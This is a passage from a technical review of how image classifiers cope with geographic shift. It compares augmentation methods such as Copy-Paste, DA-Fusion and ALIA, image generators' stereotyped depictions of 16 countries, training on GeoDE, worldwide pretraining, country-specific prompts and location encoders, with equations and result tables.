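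"Source" and "target" are therefore sets of camera sites here, not countries. A zebra looks much the same at every site, so the shift is mostly in context, with some prior shift because the mix of species differs between cameras. The results provide evidence about unfamiliar surroundings but little about unfamiliar designs.

### Moving an animal to another camera

All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background. If the camera that photographs most of the zebras has a fallen log in view, a network may learn to treat the log as a sign of a zebra. Gao and colleagues break this link with Copy-Paste, which pastes the animal onto a background from another camera.

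The program first needs an outline of the animal. A detector finds the animal and draws a box around it, and a second network traces its shape inside the box. The result is a mask $m$, which is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. The program then lists the empty training pictures from every camera that has photographed the same species. It picks one of these, $b$, at random and pastes the animal from the original picture $x$ onto it:

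$$x'=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot b .$$

Copy-Paste moves only the animal, so the new picture keeps the full label of the original, whereas CutMix has to divide the label. The program leaves the original unchanged if it is empty or if no suitable background exists. Backgrounds are rarely scarce, because 48,021 of the training pictures are empty.

### Why the habitat should stay

For backgrounds, the program uses only empty pictures from cameras that have photographed the species, so a zebra usually lands in another savanna. The habitat is a useful clue at any camera, since an elephant is likely in a Kenyan savanna and almost impossible in a Guatemalan forest. Many of the animals are blurred, distant or half hidden, so a network may need the habitat to identify them. Other background details, such as the number of trees in view, are particular to one camera and don't help identify zebras in general.

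Gao and colleagues divide an image's features into four groups: the animal itself, random variation unrelated to the site, site-dependent features that help predict the species everywhere (such as habitat), and site-dependent features that correlate with the species only by chance (such as the log). Standard augmentation varies the random features. Methods that aim for complete invariance to the site vary both the habitat and the log. Targeted augmentation varies the log but keeps the habitat.

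They then analysed a simplified model in which the label is a number and the prediction is a weighted sum of features. Each site has average values $\mu_{\text{hab}}$ for its habitat features and $\mu_{\text{log}}$ for its coincidental ones, drawn independently. The label is

$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}\cdot x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{hab}}\cdot\mu_{\text{hab}}+\text{noise},$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ describes the animal. The coincidental features have no effect on $y$, but with few sites they can appear to have one. Suppose there are only two cameras, one in a savanna with a log and one in a forest without. Log and savanna then always occur together, and a million more pictures from these cameras would not separate them. More sites would, and so would an augmentation that varies the log while keeping the savanna.

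Let $D$ be the number of training sites and $p$ the number of site-dependent features. Let $C$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all site-dependent features. With unlimited pictures from each site, the expected extra error $E$ at new sites is

$$E_{\text{invariant}}=C,\qquad E_{\text{standard}}\ge C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)\ \text{for } D<p,\qquad E_{\text{targeted}}=O\!\left(\frac{\log D}{D}\right).$$

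The last expression means that the error under targeted augmentation shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D/D$, once there are enough sites to learn the habitat features. The middle expression also applies to training without augmentation, because standard augmentation teaches a model to ignore random variation, which it would learn to do anyway from unlimited pictures.

The team's simulations used 505 site-dependent features, of which only five were useful. By the formula, standard augmentation with 50 sites leaves an extra error of at least $1-50/505$, or 90%, of $C$. With these numbers, the proof that targeted augmentation does better covers only about 240 to 310 sites, but in the simulations it did better well beyond that range. Standard augmentation helped when the simulated dataset was small, but it helped less than targeted augmentation unless there were very many sites.

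The theory assumes that new sites come from the same population as the training sites, and this is its weak point when the country changes. French shops are not a random sample of North American shops. A feature can also be useful throughout the source and misleading in the target, as a bathroom background is for recognizing toothbrushes. The designer of the augmentation has to know which features will stop being useful, and cannot learn this from the source images alone.

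### Results at new cameras

The table gives macro F1 scores for a ResNet-50. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. MixUp blends two whole pictures, Cutout blanks out part of a picture, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes.

| Training | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
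| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 45.5 | 28.9 | 16.6 |
| Cutout | 47.9 | 32.6 | 15.3 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Copy-Paste, any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Copy-Paste, cameras that saw the species | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |
| Copy-Paste, same country | 49.3 | 36.7 | 12.6 |

Copy-Paste with the species rule gained 6.3 points at new cameras, about twice the 3.1 points gained by RandAugment, the best standard method. The standard errors are at most 0.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. RandAugment helped almost as much at familiar cameras (2.4 points) as at new ones, while Copy-Paste helped considerably more at new ones, as would be expected if Copy-Paste makes the network rely less on particular backgrounds.

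Pasting onto any background gains 4.5 points, so about 70% of the total benefit comes from separating the animal from its own camera. The habitat rule adds another 1.8 points. Restricting the backgrounds to the same country, using rough coordinates available for about half of the cameras, works equally well, so the species rule seems to preserve habitat without requiring camera locations.

Four methods that try to make a network invariant to the site scored between 27.8 and 30.3 at new cameras, which was no real improvement on the unaugmented network. One of them, CDAN, lowered accuracy on GeoNet.

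Even so, the best networks lose more than 12 points at new cameras. Gao and colleagues did not train a model on those cameras, so we don't know how much of the loss could be recovered. They also fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, which scored 43.5 at new cameras without augmentation and 45.5 with Copy-Paste. Switching to CLIP helped about twice as much as augmenting the ResNet-50, though CLIP is a larger network.

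Targeted augmentation can help much more when the difference is simple. Gao and colleagues also tested it on microscope slides, where a network has to detect tumours and each hospital's stains have slightly different colours. Their program splits a picture into the amounts of each stain, randomly changes those amounts, and recombines them. This raised accuracy at a new hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%, while RandAugment reached 75.3%. A short formula can cover most of the variation in stains, but no such formula exists for the differences between kitchens.

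A third test, on recognising birds from spectrograms of recordings, allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap augmentation closed. Pasting calls onto background noise from the same region raised macro F1 at new microphones from 27.8 to 37.8, while the best standard method reached 31.8. On part of the test set, a model trained on recordings from the new microphones scored 28 points higher than one trained on recordings from the original microphones. If that gap was the same across the whole test set, pasting calls closed about a third of it.

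For household objects, the equivalent would be to paste a toothbrush into images of kitchens and bedrooms. With suitable backgrounds, that could reduce context shift, but the toothbrush itself would look the same.

### Altering photographs with an image generator

An image generator can change the object too. Most of the generators used for this are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

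$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. A network then learns to predict the noise from $x_t$ and a text description. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text.

DA-Fusion, which Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*, uses a generator called Stable Diffusion to alter labelled photographs. It begins by teaching the generator a new word for each category. The generator represents words as lists of numbers, so the program adds a new list $w$ and adjusts only those numbers to minimise

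$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,\text{“a photo of a }w\text{”})\big\|^2$$

on the few labelled photographs of that category. Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of the noise. The new word lets the generator draw things that it has no name for.

Next, the program adds noise to a labelled photograph and has the generator remove it, using a description that contains the new word. If $a_t=0.25$, the mixture weights the photograph by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. The photograph's broad layout can remain, but the generator has to fill in much of the detail. The program randomly chooses whether to start a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the way towards pure noise, and starting closer to pure noise changes the photograph more.

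The program makes ten altered versions of each photograph and gives them the original label. Each time a photograph comes up in training, there is a 50% chance that an altered version replaces it. The method relies on the new word and what remains of the original photograph to keep the label correct.

Trabucco and colleagues compared DA-Fusion with flips and rotations, using only a few labelled examples per category. They tested on everyday objects from the standard PASCAL VOC and COCO collections and on drone pictures of leafy spurge, an invasive plant. They noted that Stable Diffusion had probably learned from thousands of pictures of trains and cats, so a classifier trained on its output might benefit from those pictures rather than from the method.

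The DA-Fusion paper tests two safeguards against the generator relying on what it had already learned about the categories. One alters the generator's weights so that it can no longer draw a category from its name, and the other only leaves the name out of the description. DA-Fusion gained up to 5 percentage points on the everyday objects with the first safeguard and up to 10 with the second. The paper concludes that part of the gain comes from the generator's earlier training on the categories. Some of the remaining 5 points may as well, since a generator that can't draw a "train" on request may still use what it learned about wheels, rails and windows.

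This objection applies less to the leafy spurge test, because a search of web images found close-ups of related plants but no views of spurge from above. DA-Fusion still improved accuracy there, so a generator can help without having seen a category from the relevant angle. But in all these experiments the training and test pictures came from the same collections, so the experiments do not test a change of location.

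### Edits guided by descriptions of the surroundings

DA-Fusion gives little control over what changes in a photograph. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALIA, a method that uses text to direct the changes toward the surroundings. One model writes captions for a set of images, and a language model condenses 200 of them into fewer than ten descriptions of settings. Stable Diffusion then edits each training photograph to fit a description, such as "in a forest in the dark".

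Some edits fail, so ALIA filters them in two stages. CLIP first removes pictures that no longer seem to show an animal. A classifier trained on the original photographs then checks the rest. Let $t_k$ be its average confidence in the correct answer on training photographs of category $k$. If it assigns an edited picture to $k$ with a confidence of at least $t_k$, ALIA discards the picture. A confident correct answer suggests that the edit changed too little, and a confident wrong answer suggests that it turned the animal into something else.

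The team tested ALIA on a small subset of iWildCam, with 6,052 training images covering six kinds of animal and an "empty" category. The test images came from two cameras not used in training.

| Added to the training pictures | Accuracy at new cameras (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5 |
| RandAugment | 73.0 |
| Real pictures from other cameras | 74.1 |
| Images generated from text alone | 75.6 |
| CutMix | 77.6 |
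| ALIA | 84.9 |

ALIA scored 17 points higher than training on the original set alone and 7 points higher than CutMix, the best standard method here. It also did better than adding about 2,200 real pictures, but those came from cameras other than the two test cameras, so the network trained on them is not a target-trained model. ALIA also had some information about the target, because Dunlap and colleagues took its descriptions from empty pictures of the test sites. They acknowledge that this may partly explain why it beat the real pictures.

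Most of ALIA's gain didn't depend on that information. Editing images with the all-purpose description "in the wild" raised accuracy to 79.9%. Descriptions based on the test sites raised it to 82.6%, and filtering raised it to 84.9%. Results varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs, so neither of the last two steps made a clear difference on its own.

The descriptions mattered more on the Waterbirds dataset, where the shift is entirely in the backgrounds. Its training pictures show land birds only in front of forest and water birds only in front of water, while its test pictures mix birds and backgrounds evenly. Accuracy was 63.6% with edits based on an all-purpose description and 70.2% with edits based on descriptions of varied settings, and it varied by less than 1.5 points between runs.

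The camera result is also less general than its size suggests. Impalas, elephants and cattle make up 94% of the test pictures but only 35% of the original training pictures, so the score mostly measures how well a network recognises three species at two places. CutMix did well here but was the worst of the standard methods in the larger test by Gao and colleagues, so results can change a lot with the choice of cameras and categories.

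Standard augmentation can still do better when the location doesn't change. On a dataset of 200 bird species, RandAugment reached 72.9% accuracy and ALIA 72.2%. Dunlap and colleagues reran their experiments after another programmer found a bug in their code, and they note that standard methods now do better on this dataset. Accuracy on the birds rose until they had added about 1,000 edited pictures, a fifth of the original training set, and then began to fall. With pictures generated from text alone, it fell almost immediately.

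ALIA would need changes to deal with design shift, because it is designed to vary things that should not affect the label, such as location, weather and time of day. Its filter could also remove the most useful pictures. Suppose an edit produced a realistic Asian oil lamp and the source classifier classified it as a bouquet with high confidence, as the GeoNet network did with a real one. The filter would discard the picture as a failed edit, although it shows the kind of lamp the classifier needs to learn.

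### Pictures of 16 countries

A more direct way to adapt a classifier to a new country would be to ask an image generator for "a photo of a stove in Nigeria" and train on the results. A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that trained a classifier on images generated for named countries and tested it on real photographs from those countries, though one may exist. The best available evidence is about the generated images themselves.

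Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, examined 160,000 pictures from four generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They requested ten kinds of object and scene, including houses, cars, chairs, stoves and shopfronts, in each of 16 countries. Language models wrote questions about the pictures, such as what kind of roof a house has, and a vision-language model answered them. On a sample of 240 questions, its answers matched those of human annotators 86% of the time.

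The team then measured how varied the answers were. If a question has $K$ possible answers and a share $q_k$ of the pictures receives answer $k$, the diversity score is

$$\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\log q_k .$$

With four kinds of roof, the score is 0 if every house has the same kind and 1 if all four are equally common. If half the houses have one kind and half have another, it is $(2-1)/(4-1)$, or about 0.33.

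By this measure, newer versions of Stable Diffusion generate less varied objects. The score fell from 0.51 for version 2.1 to 0.45 for version 3 and 0.40 for version 3.5, while FLUX.1-dev scored 0.42. Generated backgrounds were even less varied, averaging 0.31. Real photographs from GeoDE scored 0.60 for objects and 0.42 for backgrounds. Photographs less carefully posed than GeoDE's might score higher.

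For some countries and objects, most of the generated pictures show the same stereotype. Version 3.5 put stone walls on 99% of Egyptian houses and brick walls on 88% of British ones. Across the four generators, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States showed a paved one.

The generators also portrayed some countries as much poorer than others. On a scale from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxurious), pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, and those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Part of this difference may be accurate, since average incomes differ, but Basu and colleagues did not compare the pictures with living standards. The lack of variety within each country is a clearer fault, because no country has only poor homes or only rich ones. FLUX.1-dev had a different bias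 and made nearly everything look polished. The condition of the objects in its pictures averaged 4.73 out of 5.

For a classifier, low variety limits how much the generated pictures can help. Suppose that stoves in the target country come in four equally common designs and a classifier recognises 40% of each. If a generator draws only one of them, and training on its pictures raises accuracy on that design to 80%, overall accuracy rises to

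$$\tfrac14\times80+\tfrac34\times40=50\%.$$

If it drew all four equally well, accuracy would reach 80%. A generator that mostly draws poor homes might still be useful, because classifiers make the most errors on Dollar Street pictures from such homes. The generated pictures would have to show real designs, however, and the *GeoDiv* scores measure variety and apparent wealth, not whether a particular stove design exists.

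### Where an unfamiliar design comes from

Copy-Paste uses only the training pictures, so any improvement comes from using them better. Generated pictures also draw on the much larger collection that the generator was trained on. If the generator draws a realistic Nigerian stove of a kind missing from the classifier's training set, either its own training data contained such stoves or it combined familiar parts into the right design by luck. In the second case, people would need photographs of real stoves to tell which of its designs were right.

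Any improvement from generated pictures therefore comes partly from outside data. The captioned web collections used to train image generators also have the geographic skew described at the start, so generators are likely to be least reliable for the places where classifiers most need improvement.

Using a generator's training pictures directly may be better than generating new ones if those pictures already contain the useful information. *A data augmentation perspective on diffusion models and retrieval* tested this on simple recognition tasks. Adapting a generator to the task worked better than only prompting it with written descriptions, but retrieving similar pictures from its training data worked better than either. Retrieved photographs also have the advantage of showing real objects. However, the tasks did not involve a change of country, and the training data of many commercial generators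 is not public.

A fair test of augmentation for a change of country would train the same classifier with three equally sized sets of extra images in turn: images generated without naming a country, images generated for the target country, and real web photographs retrieved for that country. It would also include a model trained on data from the target country. GeoDE would be a suitable test set, since it shares several categories with *GeoDiv*. If naming the country made little difference, the gain would come from more varied images in general. If the retrieved photographs did best, generating images would be unnecessary.

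## Adding images, text and location from the target region

Real photographs from the target region don't depend on what an image generator has learned, so they provide a standard for judging augmentation. Written descriptions and map coordinates carry less information, but they are usually much easier to get.

### Labelled photographs from six regions

Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced most of an ImageNet training set with GeoDE photographs, keeping the total at 38,353 images so that any gain had to come from the images' content rather than their number. They compared the original ImageNet set with a mixed set of 8,533 ImageNet images and 29,820 GeoDE images, the latter spread evenly over the six regions. In both cases, they trained only a final layer on features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled Flickr images. The table gives accuracy on GeoDE test images.

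| Region | ImageNet only (%) | ImageNet and GeoDE (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7 | 86.7 | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3 | 86.5 | 19.2 |
| Americas | 68.6 | 89.1 | 20.5 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 88.2 | 18.8 |
| Europe | 69.9 | 90.0 | 20.1 |

Average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the disparity halved from 7.2 points to 3.6. But accuracy also rose by 20 points in Europe, where the objects should have been the most familiar. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than geography. GeoDE's training and test pictures were taken under the same rules for lighting and framing, and they look different enough from web images that a simple classifier could tell them from ImageNet pictures 96% of the time.

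The new training set removed between 59% and 67% of the errors in every region. Removing a similar share of errors everywhere shrinks the gap between regions, so the smaller disparity is only weak evidence that the classifier learned regional designs. In a more convincing second experiment, the team added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time, again removing an equal number of ImageNet pictures, and compared the accuracy gain in that region with the gain in Europe. The region that supplied the pictures always gained more. This was true even when the pictures came from Europe, which was compared with the Americas and had started with fewer errors to correct. Accuracy was still rising when the team had used all the available pictures.

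To check that the benefit wasn't limited to GeoDE's style of photograph, the team tested both classifiers on 13 categories of Dollar Street pictures. The more varied training pictures raised accuracy from 60% to 69%. (The plain mean of the 13 published category figures rises from 67% to 74%, so the team probably gave larger categories more weight.) Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 49% to 65% for hand soap, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves.

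How people take the photographs also matters a great deal. On Dollar Street, a classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to match one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. On GeoDE, training on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures could not match training on 250 GeoDE pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a GeoDE picture is more useful for training. Both results also suggest that a few hundred photographs taken under the conditions in which a classifier will be used can be as useful as thousands taken under different ones.

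### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer gives each category $k$ a score of $w_k\cdot\varphi(x)+b_k$, where $\varphi(x)$ are the picture's features. Retraining only this layer changes the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ but not the features. This needs little data and computation, but it works only if the features already separate an unfamiliar stove from a cupboard.

Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on Dollar Street pictures. Its accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, probably mostly because it learned the dataset's labels. Pictures of the same home may also appear in both the training and test sets.

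GeoDE gives a fairer test, because the network was not trained on any of its pictures. GeoDE's labels also caused the original network less trouble, since the scoring accepted, for example, any of five ImageNet categories as a chair. On the 20 categories that GeoDE shares with Dollar Street, retraining raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.0%. Some of this gain may have nothing to do with geography. After retraining on household objects, the network is less likely to choose one of ImageNet's many animal categories, which makes a test on household objects easier.

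The effect on disparity is less clear. In the paper's main results, disparity fell from 17.1 points to 5.5 on Dollar Street and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE, but the appendix, which also covers smaller training sets, gives different disparities for the same experiment.

| Share of Dollar Street training pictures | Accuracy, Dollar Street (%) | Disparity, Dollar Street (points) | Accuracy, GeoDE (%) | Disparity, GeoDE (points) |
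|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.8 | 9.2 | 71.5 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 62.1 | 5.9 | 77.9 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 69.5 | 3.3 | 75.8 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 73.5 | 3.1 | 76.2 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 75.7 | 2.7 | 76.2 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 76.9 | 1.8 | 76.6 | 4.3 |

The accuracies for the full training set agree with the main results, but the disparities are 1.8 on Dollar Street and 4.3 on GeoDE, instead of 5.5 and 1.6. They would agree, within the margins of error, if the two disparity columns in the main table were swapped. In that case, retraining removed most of the gap on Dollar Street but hardly changed the one on GeoDE. This reading is more likely because the disparities in the Dollar Street column fall steadily.

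GeoDE accuracy stopped rising after the first tenth of the training images, while Dollar Street accuracy kept rising. A small number of varied household images seems to give most of the benefit that carries over to another dataset.

### Pretraining on pictures from the whole world

Retraining the last layer can't add features that the network lacks, so the pretraining images matter too. An early hint came from DINOv2, which learned without labels from an automatically curated image collection. Of the 98 models that Richards and colleagues tested, it had the smallest gap between Europe and Africa on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, although its gap on Dollar Street was still large. They took this as a sign that careful selection of training data helps. The evidence is thin, because which of 98 models comes out best is partly luck, and the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had a gap of only 3.1 points.

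In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training data by training SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, from scratch on three versions of one web collection. The first had only pictures with English captions. The second had pictures from the whole world with captions in many languages, and the third had the same pictures with all captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version to measure chance variation, each on 10 billion picture-caption pairs.

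For picture $i$ with features $x_i$ and caption $j$ with features $y_j$, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp\big(z_{ij}\,(b-t\,x_i\cdot y_j)\big)\big),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the caption belongs to the picture and −1 if it doesn't, and the model learns $t$ and $b$. Training therefore makes the features of a picture similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, without any further training.

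| Test | English captions only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Training on worldwide pictures with translated captions helped most with landmarks. A model trained on English captions labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower, while one trained on the worldwide collection got it right. The gains on household objects were only 1.0 to 1.4 points, and without translation they were smaller and within chance variation. One likely reason is that the tests use English category names, and a model may learn little about the English word "stove" from a picture of a stove with a Korean caption.

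Disparity fell by more than these averages suggest. When trained on English captions only, the model's accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for households with incomes under about $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Worldwide training with translation reduced the gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose in Africa and South America but fell in North America and Europe, so some of the narrowing came from lower accuracy in the regions where it had been highest.

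That loss may be avoidable. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on the worldwide collection and then briefly on English captions matched the English-only models on ImageNet and similar tests, and still did better on the geographically varied ones. Models that started with English captions remained behind on the varied tests even after further training on worldwide data.

The team also used each model's features to train a simple classifier to predict where a picture came from, with at most 25 examples per place. It worked better with features from the worldwide models. The models that performed better on other regions therefore had features that contained more information about the region, which is a problem for the adaptation methods that try to make pictures from different regions indistinguishable.

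*SigLIP 2* (2025) introduced a multilingual family of models that were more accurate than the original SigLIP models on most of the geographic tests. The accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street shrank only slightly, from 32.0 points to 30.4 for one large version, and stayed between about 28 and 33 points across the sizes tested. At least up to this generation of models, average accuracy has improved more clearly than disparity.

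### Describing local designs in words

Changing the text might help a model that recognises objects by comparing pictures with text to handle unfamiliar designs. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues tried this with CLIP in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024). CLIP's usual text for a stove is "a photo of a stove". One version adds the country, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". Another uses descriptions from GPT-3, an early large language model. The team showed GPT-3 an example about Japanese bathtubs, which are short, deep and often wooden, and then asked which features would identify each category in each country.

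Let $D_g(c)$ be the descriptions of category $c$ in country $g$, and let $\varphi(d)$ be CLIP's features for a description $d$. The score of the category for a picture $x$ is the average similarity

$$s(c,x,g)=\frac{1}{|D_g(c)|}\sum_{d\in D_g(c)}\cos\big(\varphi(x),\varphi(d)\big).$$

Averaging means a picture doesn't have to match every description. The table gives results for one version of CLIP on 95 categories of Dollar Street pictures, with every category weighted equally.

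| Text | Europe (%) | Africa (%) | Asia (%) | Americas (%) | Europe–Africa gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 64.3 | 46.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 17.4 |
| General descriptions | 64.2 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 15.4 |
| Country name | 63.9 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 14.3 |
| Country descriptions | 65.2 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 15.6 |
| Country name and descriptions | 65.5 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 59.7 | 14.7 |

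Combining the country's name with descriptions raised accuracy in Africa by 3.9 points and narrowed the gap by 2.7. Descriptions that mention no country gave half of the gain in Africa and all of the gain in Asia, so some of the benefit comes from describing the object in more detail. With a slightly different version of CLIP, however, the combined text helped Europe and Africa about equally, so the gap stayed the same.

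This approach needs to know the country of every picture. Buettner and colleagues therefore developed a second method that produces one classifier for all countries. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with four lists of numbers and adjusts them on labelled pictures, here 16 per category, all from Europe. To stop the classifier from becoming too European, a second term in the loss keeps the features $w_c$ of each category close to $k_c$, the average features of its descriptions for 49 countries outside Europe:

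$$\ell(h(x),y)+\lambda\Big(1-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\cos(w_c,k_c)\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

Accuracy in Africa rose to 57.2%, about 10 points above the original CLIP. The same training without the second term already reached 53.9%, so the European pictures account for most of the gain. They would have taught the model what the Dollar Street labels mean, though they can't have taught it much about African designs. The descriptions added the other 3.3 points. Compared with training on European pictures alone, they helped low-income homes (2.5 points) hardly more than high-income ones (2.1 points).

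When the training pictures from GeoNet's object dataset were American, the descriptions raised accuracy in Asia from 51.2% to 53.9% and lowered it in the United States from 58.7% to 57.6%. The best earlier method of this kind reached 52.6% in Asia. These gains are modest, but every adaptation method that the GeoNet team tested with a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy in Asia.

A language model can also get a country wrong or reduce it to a stereotype. GPT-3 mentioned mud and bright colours mostly for African homes, and balconies for homes in Europe and Asia. The image generators in *GeoDiv* had a similar fault. A description that suits rural houses may make a city apartment harder to recognise, and an average over 49 countries may not describe any of them well.

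### Text for animals on another continent

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, compared text descriptions of pictures with text descriptions of species. They trained on wildlife-camera pictures from the Serengeti and tested on pictures from the southwestern United States. A vision-language model, LLaVA, describes the animal in each picture, and a text encoder turns the description into features. A small trainable network then adjusts these features to make them easier to compare with ChatGPT's descriptions of each species.

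The score of a species combines two similarities,

$$S=\alpha\cos(v,t)+(1-\alpha)\cos(u,t),$$

where $v$ are the features of the picture, $u$ the adjusted features of LLaVA's description, and $t$ the average features of the species descriptions. With $\alpha=0.5$, both count equally. The idea is that words about an animal's stripes or ears should change less between continents than the lighting and background in the picture.

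The American dataset splits its test pictures into those from cameras that also supplied its training pictures and those from other cameras. Both groups are new to a model trained in Africa. In the table, an adapter is a small set of extra layers trained on top of a frozen model, and Long-CLIP is a version of CLIP that accepts longer text.

| Model | Trained on | First camera group (%) | Second camera group (%) |
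|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No camera pictures | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| Long-CLIP | No camera pictures | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 27.5 | 16.2 |
| Long-CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 30.4 | 18.7 |
| WildCLIP-LwF | Serengeti | 43.7 | 40.2 |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1 | 40.0 |
| WildIng | United States | 84.1 | 75.8 |

WildIng is clearly the best on the first group among the models trained without American pictures, and about level with WildCLIP-LwF, an earlier method, on the second. How much it closes the gap to the version trained on American pictures depends on the baseline. It closes about 37% of the gap from Long-CLIP with an adapter, but from Long-CLIP without any camera training it closes 18% for the first group and 6% for the second.

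The two answers differ because ordinary training on African pictures made the models much worse in America. CLIP with an adapter scored 84.8% in the Serengeti and 16.2% on the second American group, less than half of what CLIP scored there without the training. The two datasets contain different species, so the difference of nearly 69 points isn't due to geography alone. Still, a team that starts with a broadly trained model should check whether training on one region has made it worse elsewhere.

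The wording of the text had a large effect. When Santamaria and colleagues left out LLaVA's and ChatGPT's descriptions and compared each picture with phrases such as "a photo captured by a camera trap", untrained Long-CLIP scored 46.7% and 37.2%. The full method adds only about three points, and its results varied by about two points between training runs. Replacing ChatGPT with any of three other language models lowered accuracy on the first group from 50% to about 29%. Because changing the language model can lower accuracy by 20 points, the method needs careful testing before anyone uses it in a new place.

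### Telling the classifier where it is

Many photographs come with coordinates. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, feed these to the classifier $h$ along with the picture. A location encoder $e$ turns the coordinates $s$ into a list of features, and the classifier uses them together with those of the picture $x$. During training, a second small network $r$ tries to guess from the location features which group $d$ the place belongs to, such as its continent or its type of habitat. The loss is

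$$\ell\big(h(x,e(s)),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(r(e(s)),d\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.2$. The second term encourages the encoder to give similar features to places in the same group. The group-guessing network has no further use after training.

Two of the four datasets consist of satellite images, so they provide little evidence about photographs taken at ground level. The table gives results for the group with the lowest score. The last column shows the best of several versions of the method on each dataset, so its scores are slightly higher than a version chosen in advance would get.

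| Dataset | Pictures | Groups | Without location | With location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Satellite images of land use | Continents | 47.6% | 55.8% |
| PovertyMap | Satellite images, to predict wealth | Urban and rural | 0.45 (correlation) | 0.57 (correlation) |
| iNat-Biomes | Photographs of species | 14 habitats | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| YFCC | Flickr photographs from the United States | Urban and rural | 48.1% | 49.2% |

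Location helped a lot with species but hardly at all with ordinary Flickr photographs. One of the simpler ways to use coordinates suggests why. It multiplies the classifier's score for each category by the probability of finding that category at that place. If a blurred bird scores equally for two species, and one is nine times as common there, the common one ends up with nine times the score. This corrects for prior shift and can settle an ambiguous picture, but it doesn't teach the classifier to recognise objects that look different in the target region, such as mailboxes.

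A more flexible combination could learn that stoves look different in one country, but only from labelled stoves in that country or places like it. In all of these tests, every group in the test set also appears in the training set, in a different proportion. Given coordinates from a country with no training pictures, the encoder would have to extrapolate from other places. The YFCC test doesn't involve a change of country, so none of these tests measures whether coordinates help classify household objects in a new country.

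The second loss term added little for species classification, where joining location features to image features had alone brought the weakest habitat to 70.7%. The term mattered more on FMoW, where the best version gained 8.2 points on the weakest continent but lost half a point of average accuracy.

### What each approach costs

The approaches need very different things from the target region. GeoDE's images cost $1.08 each, so the 4,970 training pictures for one region cost about $5,400, and those for all six regions about $32,000, not counting the researchers' time. Retraining a model's last layer might take far fewer pictures. In Richards and colleagues' experiments, GeoDE accuracy levelled off after about 1,700 Dollar Street pictures, if they used the standard training set of 17,228 that Pouget and colleagues describe.

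| Approach | Needed from the target region | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on GeoDE | About 5,000 labelled photographs per region | Collecting the photographs |
| Retraining the last layer | Perhaps 1,700 labelled photographs across all regions | Collecting the photographs |
| Worldwide pretraining | Web pictures with captions | About 40,000 processor core-hours per model |
| Country descriptions | Names of the target countries | One language-model query per category and country |
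| WildIng | Names of the target species | Half an hour of training, then a description of every new picture |
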